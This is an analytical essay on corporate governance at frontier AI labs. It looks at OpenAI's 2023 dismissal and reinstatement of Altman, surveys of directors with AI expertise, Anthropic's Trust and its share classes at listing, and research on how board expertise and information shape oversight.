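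Whether directors asked the right questions helps distinguish a lack of expertise from a lack of information. The board lacked expertise if nobody asked a question that only a specialist would have thought of and that would have been answered truthfully. If directors asked and got a false answer, the problem was information. Most of Toner's complaints are about false answers or about matters, such as a product launch, that any experienced director could have asked about. Questions about scoring rules and training methods are more likely to require a specialist, but there is no record of how often OpenAI's directors failed to ask them.

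### How few company directors are AI experts

Studies find very few AI experts among company directors. In 2024 the stock index provider MSCI used the language model GPT-4 to read the biographies of 24,035 directors of companies in its worldwide index. It classed 2.4% as having direct AI expertise, such as professional experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in computational linguistics. About one in five companies had such a director, while 97% had a director with financial expertise.

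In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a later MSCI study, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood examined 14,528 people who served on the boards of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets between December 2021 and June 2025. They counted 286 AI experts, again about 2%. The share of boards with at least one expert rose from 15% to 25%. Their definition was generous, including people who had overseen AI policy or directed investments in AI. But they may have missed some experts, because they found no published biography for 21% of the directors and classed them all as non-experts.

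The accounting firm EY found that 37% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index cited AI experience for at least one director in their 2026 filings to shareholders, up from 11% in 2022. The share of individual directors with cited AI experience rose from 1% to 5%. Part of the increase may come from companies advertising experience their directors already had, because investors have started asking about it. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2.7% of directors in 2025. In a wider group of 3,048 American companies, the shareholder advisory firm ISS found 481 (16%) with an AI-skilled director in January 2026, and only 128 with two or more.

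Two much-quoted figures need care. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* reported in April 2026 that only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. That number is out of date. It appears to be an ISS figure, described in *AI: Are Boards Paying Attention?*, from filings of September 2022 to September 2023. Axios also credits McKinsey with finding that 66% of directors say their boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, but McKinsey was quoting another survey, apparently the one by Marks and colleagues. The figure in Marks and colleagues' previous survey was 79%.

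Nearly all these companies use AI rather than build it, so it matters less if their directors know little about it. Information technology companies are a closer comparison with the labs, and by Tufford and colleagues' count, 53% of their boards had at least one AI expert. Companies in other industries can recruit AI experts too. Coca-Cola and Alimentation Couche-Tard, a Canadian convenience store operator, each have two on their boards who pass the strictest version of the MSCI test.

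That strict version measures whether a board has integrated its expert, and only 14% of boards passed. The experts most often failed because they held no leadership post and sat on none of the main committees. To pass, a director must also own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or be subject to a policy requiring directors to hold shares. Every trustee of Anthropic's Trust would fail, whatever they knew about AI, because they hold no financial stake.

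A bigger limitation for judging the labs is that these counts do not separate skill in safety evaluation from other experience with AI. Someone who ran a team building film recommendation software would count as an expert, as would someone who designs tests for deceptive behaviour. Probably far fewer than 2% of outside directors can judge a safety evaluation.

The counts also cannot show that a shortage of experts makes oversight fail. McKinsey cites an MIT study in which companies with digitally and AI-savvy boards beat their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, a measure of profit. This may be because profitable companies attract such directors. Profit may also be a poor measure of oversight at a lab, because its board might serve the public mission best by delaying a profitable model.

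### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board that dismissed Altman had six members, including Altman himself.

| Director | Position | Technical background |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Studied computer science without graduating; startup founder and investor |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Software engineer; former chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company |
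| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Leading machine learning researcher |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Software engineer; former chief technology officer of Facebook |
| Helen Toner | Outside director; Georgetown University | AI policy researcher |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director; entrepreneur | Worked at robotics and 3D-mapping companies |

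This board was very technical by the standards of ordinary companies. None of the three outside directors was a machine learning researcher, but Sutskever voted with them, and few people knew more about the subject. Fortune (2023) reports that a contest to recruit him helped end Musk's friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Since July 2023 he had also co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

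Sutskever's sworn accounts of how he prepared the case against Altman suggest that his expertise did very little to help the board weigh evidence. If the expertise explanation is right, having him as a director should have made the board better at this.

### How Sutskever gathered his evidence

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Gold and Delouya write that he spent months. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but not planning it, because it did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He thought the request for screenshots, which led to his memo, had most likely come from D'Angelo.

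Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, with whom he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reports. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said in the deposition. He repeated her claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Murati had apparently heard the claim about Altman from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap, and he did not ask Brockman about the claim concerning him. The memo also suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. He answered "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo.

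One part of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, the company's lawyer, thought of the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time, he had thought he knew Altman's position, but only second-hand.

As OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, Ilya Sutskever could presumably have found out whether the company had reviewed its own model. His position and expertise should have helped here if they helped anywhere. Helen Toner, a policy researcher on the board, had made this kind of check a year earlier, when she asked for the paperwork on three additions to GPT-4.

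Murati has since repeated the accusation under oath and, as Bloomberg Government reports, also testified that Altman "undermined" her. So Sutskever may have been right to believe her. But the outside directors could easily have mistaken his memo for independent support for Murati's account, when much of it restated her account.

Secrecy might partly excuse Sutskever for not questioning people such as Kwon, since a question could have alerted Altman. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing him. But he did not give secrecy as his reason for not questioning people, and he seems to think he should have questioned them. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

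### The kind of expertise that was missing

Sutskever said in the deposition that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced". When the lawyer asked what it was inexperienced in, he replied, "In board matters."

He is not a neutral judge, because he helped lead the dismissal, changed sides within days, and still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. But his explanation is consistent with what he said about the memo and with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had acted without a full inquiry.

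It also fits the reasons for the dismissal. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). To judge that, the directors needed to compare the witnesses' accounts with each other and with documents. An experienced chair would probably have had someone other than the accusers interview Kwon and Lightcap and get the review records, and might also have asked how the staff would react. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

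Of the three kinds of expertise, the board mainly lacked experience of running boards. It had machine learning expertise, which did not help. The outside directors had little skill in safety evaluation, but they were not deciding whether a model was safe. The dismissal therefore gives little support to the explanation that directors lack technical depth, though it does not refute it. Sutskever was an executive, and if he had told the outside directors that a safety test was sound, none of them would have had the background to check.

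### Whether advisers and basic literacy are enough

Many people who advise boards think that boards can manage without an AI specialist. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, April 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argues that few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities of a good director. Those who do may have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers, and the other directors may defer to them and stop learning about AI. The memorandum does not oppose appointing an expert if a company finds a good one, but it argues that directors can oversee AI with basic literacy, regular briefings from managers, and outside advisers. Delaware law lets directors rely on such advisers in good faith if the company has chosen them with reasonable care.

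Tufford and colleagues warn that other directors may defer to a specialist instead of checking things themselves. Several investors who discussed their study thought the whole board's knowledge might matter more than one expert's. Investors told EY that they want companies to describe directors' technology skills precisely but do not expect an AI expert on every board.

This seems right for a supermarket or an insurer, and partly right for a lab. A literate director who sees "11.3 hours" can ask, as with any estimate, how certain the number is and what would change it, and an honest answer would include the other two figures. But few directors with only basic literacy would think to ask about training against the chain of thought.

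Gesser and colleagues also allow an exception for the "very small" percentage of companies where AI is so fundamental that the board needs an expert. Frontier labs belong in that group if any company does.

Another reason to treat frontier labs differently is that the executives who brief the board built the model and usually want to release it. A bank's chief technology officer, by contrast, is often briefing the board on an AI product bought from another company and has little to lose by reporting its faults. Lab executives' briefings may be inaccurate even if the law protects directors who rely on them from being sued.

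Outside advisers could correct for this if they answered to the board, but METR did not when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

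A board could hire its own evaluator, much as audit committees hire accountants, but the evaluator and the chief scientist might disagree. Accountants have agreed rules for most disputes, while experts on frontier models are still arguing about how to test them. Directors who cannot follow the argument would have to decide whether to trust the evaluator or the chief scientist, whom they would know better.

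The worry about deference is a good reason for a lab to appoint at least two outside specialists, who can disagree with each other in front of the rest of the board. In 2023 the outside directors served with one AI researcher and relied on his memo about matters in which he had no more expertise than they did.

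## The case that neither matters without power to act

By November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors had stopped trusting Sam Altman, and the board had clear legal authority to dismiss him. The four dismissed him on 17 November, but he was back five days later. According to the power explanation, better information or more expertise might have led the directors to this decision sooner, but they would still have lost because their opponents could make it unworkable.

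### How OpenAI's board lost

The board dismissed Altman on a Friday and removed Greg Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned from the company that day, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and Murati sided with them. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

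On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Nearly all of the staff backed the threat, as Gioino recounts, and the letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Murati signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

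Nobody had legally overruled the directors, and neither the investors nor the staff could vote them out. But the board needed engineers to run the company, as well as Microsoft's money and computing power. If the directors had held firm, they would have kept a company with almost no staff while its former employees continued their work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's models. It is hard to see how that would have served a mission of developing AI safely.

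Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) writes in a slide for a class on AI and corporate law that, under OpenAI's old structure, the nonprofit board keeps formal control "until investors overwhelm it". That leaves out the employees, whose threat to leave probably did more to overwhelm the board than anything the investors said. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let them cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

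The directors won some concessions. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and he accepted an outside investigation of the events. But the directors failed to get the different chief executive they had wanted.

### Would better information or better directors have changed the result?

Those who think the board failed for lack of information can reply that it lost because it could not explain why it had fired Altman. It announced that he had not been consistently candid but gave no examples, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an unexplained accusation. If the directors had received full and timely reports since 2022, they could have built up a file of documented incidents. Instead, they relied heavily on a memo made up largely of one executive's screenshots, which they could hardly publish without exposing her.

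Some evidence supports this. The outside directors had accepted Altman's explanations for years, and even Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, pressed them to justify the dismissal.

But the directors also did not disclose facts they could have documented on the first day. Toner had checked the paperwork on the GPT-4 features herself, and regulatory filings named Altman as the owner of the Startup Fund. A lack of information therefore explains only part of the board's silence, and haste or legal caution may explain the rest. It is also unclear how many employees would have changed their minds if the board had disclosed more, since they had a share sale coming up and jobs waiting at Microsoft. Toner gave her examples in public six months later and Altman kept his job, though by then he had a new board and his staff had already taken his side.

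Defenders of the expertise explanation can reply that more experienced directors would have prepared better by choosing a successor who supported the decision, speaking to Microsoft before the announcement, and having an explanation ready for the staff. The evidence for this is stronger. The board went through two interim chief executives in three days, and the first wanted Altman back. Sutskever's testimony about the directors' inexperience and WilmerHale's criticism of their haste also support it.

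However, this is an argument for experience of running boards, not for technical depth. Sutskever had about as much standing among engineers as anyone in the field, but that did not keep the staff behind the board, and by Monday he was asking for its resignation.

A well-prepared board might have won. Opposition grew over a weekend in which the directors said almost nothing, and some of the people who signed the letter might have waited if they had heard a reason to. This is a problem for the simplest form of the power explanation, because it means that a board's power comes partly from having evidence to show people and knowing how to persuade them, and is not fixed in advance by its legal rights or the size of the opposition.

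A lack of power could also explain why nobody told the board about ChatGPT in 2022. Executives have little reason to keep directors informed if they don't believe the directors could ever remove them. On this view, a board is poorly informed because it is weak. Sutskever's deposition gives this limited support. He had long thought removing Altman was unfeasible, but his reason was his fellow directors' friendship with Altman. He didn't mention fearing staff or investors, whose reaction seems to have surprised him.

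### Fried and Reiter on guardians and investors

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) look at the same events from the investors' side. They use the term "guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict, because each company raises billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up.

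Their main precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months, according to Gioino, though some of that fall may have had other causes. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

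Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but when they tried to remove him, he stayed, and the directors who cared most about safety left, along with leading safety researchers. Fried concludes that the attempt seems to have reduced safety overall. That conclusion is doubtful, since researchers worried about safety were leaving OpenAI well before 2023. Anthropic's founders, for example, had quit in 2020.

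Some companies have had guardians for a long time. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of the paper on the research site Altiorem, argues that neither company's record should reassure anyone, because the conflict between guardians and investors is much more severe at OpenAI.

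Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because investors could end the Trust, a power they call a kill switch. Fried told Gioino approvingly that the trustees "have some power" but "can't go too far". That limit is the design's central weakness for anyone who wants the trustees to stop a dangerous release, because a long delay to a profitable model is the kind of decision investors would most want to reverse.

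The paper's evidence is thin, as Fried partly concedes, because it covers only three companies and Anthropic's guardians have never faced a serious confrontation. Still, both guardian bodies that did confront a company used their formal authority and then lost to people who circumvented it. That fits the power explanation well, though the paper's aim is to warn investors.

### Who can override Anthropic's Trust

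Fried and Reiter's paper is dated 3 May 2026. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing with a new share structure that October, and the terms changed who holds the power they had described. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share |
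| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors |

The founders needed the Class F share because they had split their ownership roughly evenly and none had a large stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders keep 50.1% of the vote however much the company sells. Class A stockholders together have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside investors have less than that, because each founder also owns more than 240 million Class A shares.

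Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the Class F vote, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control it alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If they cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A stockholders' vote.

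The founders cannot abolish the Trust with the Class F vote alone, because changes to the Class T arrangement have their own conditions. But thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

The founders may not need an override. Anthropic's filing states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, a qualification that several press accounts omit. Head Topics and thezvi both describe an exception that would explain the word. For the fourth Class T seat, the trustees need the consent of the founder-dominated nominating committee.

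Suppose the trustees want to delay a model that the founders want to release. They can replace three directors with people who favour a delay. If the three directors elected by stockholders side with the founders, the result depends on the fourth Class T director. If that director votes for release, the trustees lose by four votes to three, and they cannot replace that director without the committee's agreement. Gioino reports that some board decisions also require a supermajority, so even four votes would not be enough for those.

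### Whether Fried's argument still fits

The Trust can still be overruled, but investors no longer seem to control that power. If thezvi is right, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust without any outside investor's agreement. Outside investors have less than half the votes, so they could not do the same by an ordinary majority. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's biggest backers, receive Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic has also warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions against even their long-term financial interests.

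Fried's reasoning still applies after the change. He expects trustees to avoid a fight with anyone who can remove them, and there is no obvious reason this should apply only to investors. But his prediction about what the trustees will avoid needs revising, because they now have most to fear from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

The new terms may better protect the Trust from other stockholders. If they demanded a reckless release and the founders resisted, the founders could outvote them and leave the Trust intact. But if the trustees thought the founders were being reckless, the founders could overrule them with their employees' help. A board's main job is to oversee executives, so this seems a worse weakness than the one Fried described.

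Much then depends on how independently the employees would vote. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff backed the chief executive against the board. Financial interest might sway Anthropic's employees less, since those with the most Class E votes have promised the most stock to charity. But they would still be voting on a dispute between their own managers and five outsiders whom many had probably never met.

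These arrangements end if most of the founders leave. Once fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, another 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment and the Class E shares expire. The Trust keeps its right to appoint directors as long as the Class T share remains, and Class A stockholders decide the other seats. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by investors to take it over. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. Investors would also have far more say than they do now, so Fried's original account might then fit the company better.

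### Judging a board by how its intervention ended

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 does not show that the directors who fired him lacked information or expertise. A fully informed board of specialists could have faced the same letter from the staff and the same offer from Microsoft. The evidence that the actual board was poorly informed comes from events before the vote, such as the false statement about the GPT-4 approvals, and does not depend on his return.

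Inaction is equally hard to interpret. If Anthropic's trustees never challenge a release, they may be satisfied with it, they may not have understood the risks, or they may have decided that they would lose. Supporters of the power explanation can always claim the last of these, and outsiders would find that nearly impossible to refute. The best test is whether a board does things that require no one else's cooperation or consent, such as asking for the full results of a safety test or putting its objections in writing. If directors fail to do even these things, resistance from investors or staff does not explain their inaction.

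## What expertise and information are each worth without the other

A board's power to act matters only if its directors notice that something is wrong. A lab can help them notice more by guaranteeing them better reports or by appointing directors who understand more of what they read, and it might do only one of these. A small model shows what the choice depends on, and economists have studied similar choices at other companies.

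### A simple model

The model is an illustration with made-up numbers. A board detects a problem if a sign of it reaches the directors, with probability a, and they understand the sign, with probability b. The chance of detection is therefore a × b.

A sign can reach the directors in two ways. Someone may report it unprompted, with probability r. If nobody does, a director may still ask the right question, with probability q, and get a true answer, with probability s. This gives:

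a = r + (1 − r) × q × s

Strong information rights raise r, because they oblige executives to report certain things whether or not anyone asks. Technical depth raises b, and it also raises q because specialists know better what to ask. s is the executives' candour.

Suppose non-experts ask the right question 10% of the time (q = 0.1) and understand 50% of the signs they see (b = 0.5), while experts ask it 60% of the time (q = 0.6) and understand 90% of the signs (b = 0.9). Suppose also that directors hear of a problem without asking 20% of the time under weak reporting (r = 0.2) and 80% of the time under strong information rights (r = 0.8). Finally, assume that candid executives answer truthfully 90% of the time (s = 0.9) and executives who withhold information do so 10% of the time (s = 0.1).

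Experts with weak reporting and candid executives have a 57% chance of detection, because a is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.632, and b is 0.9. Non-experts with strong rights and the same executives have a 41% chance, because a is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.818, and b is 0.5. The table shows a × b for every combination.

| Board | Candid executives | Withholding executives |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, weak reporting | 0.272 × 0.5 = 14% | 0.208 × 0.5 = 10% |
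| Experts, weak reporting | 0.632 × 0.9 = 57% | 0.248 × 0.9 = 22% |
| Non-experts, strong rights | 0.818 × 0.5 = 41% | 0.802 × 0.5 = 40% |
| Experts, strong rights | 0.908 × 0.9 = 82% | 0.812 × 0.9 = 73% |

A lab that can adopt only one remedy should appoint experts if its executives are candid, and strengthen the board's rights to information if they withhold it. With these numbers, the two remedies are equally good when executives answer truthfully about 52% of the time. People who accept the model could therefore still recommend different remedies for OpenAI if they disagree about how candid Altman was in 2022-23.

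Having both expertise and information rights is always best, but how much the second remedy adds also depends on how candid executives are. When executives are candid, expertise alone adds 43 percentage points to the worst case, rights alone add 27, and both together add 68, slightly less than the sum. When executives withhold information, expertise alone adds only 12 points because experts hear very little, and rights alone add 30 because lay directors hear nearly everything but miss half of it. Both together add 63, more than the sum.

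The ranking also depends on the kind of problem. A lay director can understand a missing committee approval about as well as an expert can. If b is 0.9 for such problems, non-experts with strong rights detect 72% of them even when executives withhold information. For a warning buried in the details of a training method, b might be only 0.2 for non-experts, so they would detect 16%, fewer than the 22% that experts detect with weak reporting.

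The model's weak point is its assumption that executives who lie nine times in ten when a director asks them something will still obey a duty to report. They might if they expect to be caught. But a right to be told helps only if somebody notices breaches, and directors who never receive a test result usually don't know that the test took place. If strong rights delivered only 30% of signs from withholding executives, non-experts would detect about 15% of problems. They would need at least 44% of the signs to match the experts' 22%.

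### Why a stricter board may hear less

In the model, executives are also equally candid with every board, but real executives may adjust what they say to who is listening. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) consider a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice, but the better-informed board also monitors more intensively. Since an independent board is a tougher monitor, the chief executive may be reluctant to share information with it. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be the best choice.

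Suppose a lab appoints experts and its executives, expecting trouble, become less candid, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.5. Under weak reporting, the experts' chance of detecting a problem falls from 57% to 40%, slightly below the 41% for non-experts with strong rights whose executives stay candid.

However, the board in Adams and Ferreira's model is strict because it is independent, not because it is expert. Executives risk more by confiding in a specialist, who is more likely to see what is wrong with a safety test, but they can also get better advice. A chief executive who is unsure how to test a new model has a good reason to consult a specialist on the board, but one who has already promised customers a release date has a good reason not to. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether appointing specialists would make a lab's executives more or less open.

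Even where a friendly board learns more, it may do less with the information, because its directors could know about a problem early but be too close to the chief executive to press the point.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of their examples, a board can overrule management. But if the board knows too little to choose for itself, and its interests overlap somewhat with management's, it does better to approve what management proposes, which leaves management with the real authority.

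In their model, the board learns about the available projects with probability E, and the chief executive does so with probability e. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the chief executive is informed, the board approves the chief executive's favourite, so the chief executive effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e. With invented values of 0.2 for E and 0.9 for e, the chief executive decides 72% of the time and the board 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough and no project goes ahead.

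Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. They note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A board that first sees a model's safety results the week before release would be in the same position.

They also work out when a chief executive whom the board can overrule will help it learn more. Let β be the share of the benefit from their best possible outcome that the chief executive can expect when an informed board picks its own favourite. If the board stays uninformed, the chief executive gets the full benefit whenever they are informed, which happens with probability e. So the chief executive gains by informing the board only if β is greater than e. A chief executive who would get half the benefit from the board's choice, and who is informed 90%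 of the time, does better to keep quiet.

A chief executive whom the board cannot overrule loses nothing by informing it and might get a useful suggestion in return. When the interests of the board and the chief executive differ greatly, a board without formal authority may therefore learn more from the chief executive than one with that authority.

Executives may also tell a weak board little because they can safely ignore it. Aghion and Tirole find that this can happen if the two sides' interests are closely aligned and reporting takes some effort. A well-informed executive who already has the right to decide may then not bother to report. So a board might hear little either because executives fear it or because they don't think it matters. Giving the board more power should help in the second case but could make executives more secretive in the first.

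In theory, even a board that knows little can guard against a seriously harmful option by refusing to approve anything until it sees evidence that rules that option out. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify, as opposed to soft information, which the recipient can treat only as a suggestion. At a lab, the same test logs might be hard information to a specialist but soft information to a lay director, who would need someone to explain them. Technical depth could therefore make a director's veto more useful even if the director never had to find a problem alone.

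### Outside directors and the cost of information

Comparing companies with and without a certain type of director cannot by itself show whether such directors help. A company in trouble may appoint more outsiders, for example, which would make outsiders look harmful. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey of this research that many board studies are best read as evidence of both how companies choose directors and what those directors do.

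*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) reduces this problem by estimating how outside directors affected performance when new rules forced companies to add them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American rules began to require an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors and, for companies on the main exchanges, an independent majority on the board. Some companies already complied, but others had to add outsiders whatever their circumstances.

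Research found that company performance rose when outsiders joined boards where they could easily learn about the company, and fell when that information was hard to get.

In an early draft of the study, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) examined 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, though the published figures may differ. They used stock analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings to judge how hard it was to get information about the company. They treated information as hard to get if few analysts followed the company, if the forecasts were wrong, or if the analysts disagreed with each other.

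On average, adding outside directors made no difference. But a typical increase in their share (one standard deviation) lowered return on assets by 2.2 percentage points at companies where information was hard to get and raised it by 1.6 points where it was easy to get. Earlier studies may have found no clear effect because the gains and losses cancelled out.

The falls in performance matter because the simple model above leaves them out, counting only the problems a board misses. A badly informed director can also push a company in the wrong direction, perhaps by blocking a sound plan or insisting on a bad one.

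The measure of information cost is indirect, though. Duchin and colleagues could not see what directors received, and analysts may also disagree about a company because its future is uncertain even to its own executives. The study is about independence, so it cannot show whether directors with more expertise would have done better with the same information.

*Board Expertise* (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014) studies directors who are also officers or directors of companies in the industries that supply a company or buy from it. These directors had a significant effect on the company's value and performance, especially where information problems were worse. They also helped companies handle shocks to their industry.

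*Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, a summary of the study by Dass and colleagues, reports that directors from related industries had a positive effect on company value and performance, which remained after correcting for how companies choose directors. Share prices also tended to rise when companies announced these appointments. This is weaker evidence of cause than evidence from a forced rule change, because the companies still chose whom to appoint and when.

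The two studies are fairly consistent. Outsiders in general did worst where information was hard to get, but outsiders who already knew the surrounding industries helped most where information problems were severe. Background knowledge seems to make up for some of what a company's reports leave out, much as a higher q does in the model.

But much of what these directors know is about markets outside the company rather than what its executives are doing, so they may help mainly by informing managers. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* supports this reading. Companies with more directors from related industries issued more accurate forecasts, even where those directors were unlikely to be monitoring anyone. Here the information was flowing from the board to management, whereas oversight requires it to flow from management to the board.

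There is some evidence that industry knowledge also improves monitoring. CEIBS's *Experience Matters for Effectiveness of Independent Board Directors* reports that companies did less earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better) when independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Those directors had a narrow task and a set of accounts to inspect, which is closer to the job of a lab's safety committee than giving general advice about the market.

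Dass and colleagues also explain why some companies do not appoint directors from related industries. A director from a supplier or customer may have a conflict of interest or pass secrets to rivals. Board seats are limited, so appointing one kind of expert leaves less room for others. American antitrust law stops companies from appointing directors from direct competitors, who would know the most.

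All these drawbacks apply to AI labs, and the antitrust rule could be the most serious. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work at competing labs. The related industries include chip makers and cloud companies, which profit when labs train and run larger models. That leaves academics, former employees and people from government or nonprofit testing groups, some of whom will have lost touch with current methods by the time they join.

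Companies can also change what outside directors hear by putting more of their own managers on the board. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009) suggest that this weakens the chief executive's control over information, because other insiders can speak to the outside directors directly. They found that chief executives had lower pay and less influence at companies with a higher share of inside directors, although the benefit shrank as the number of insiders grew. OpenAI's board had three insiders in 2022, but this did not ensure that the outside directors heard about ChatGPT. Insiders may stay silent for a long time if they depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

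### Financial experts on the boards of banks

Banks offer the closest large-scale test of the expertise explanation. Their products can be too complicated for lay directors to follow, and after the 2007-08 financial crisis many reformers blamed boards that did not understand what their banks were buying.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and considerably worse during it.

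*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010 draft) covers between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. A director counted as an expert if they worked at a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none.

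One explanation is that the experts understood the risks and wanted to take them. Governments insure deposits and may rescue large banks, so shareholders keep the profits from a risky bet while others bear part of the loss if it fails badly. An expert director who served shareholders well would have encouraged such bets. The published study reports that the results do not come from powerful chief executives picking friendly experts to approve their plans.

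The paper cautions that financial experts may not have caused the risk-taking, since banks with an appetite for risk may have sought them out and might have taken the same risks without them. In the draft, the link between financial expertise and poor share performance also disappeared across the full sample once the analysis accounted for the banks' property loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, though it remained for the larger banks.

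Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) take a more favourable view of expertise in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* They revisit an earlier study by two of them, which scored every supervisory board member at 29 large German banks on 14 points of education, financial experience and management experience. Banks with higher-scoring boards had smaller losses in the crisis.

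The public-sector banks had markedly less competent boards, and several lost heavily. But public banks differ from private ones in other ways, and with only 29 banks it is hard to separate the effect of the directors from that of the owners. Hau and colleagues accept that they have no direct evidence that board competence affected the banks' results, but they find it very plausible. They ask why successful banks would pay for competent directors who contributed nothing. One possible answer is that able people prefer to join the boards of healthy banks.

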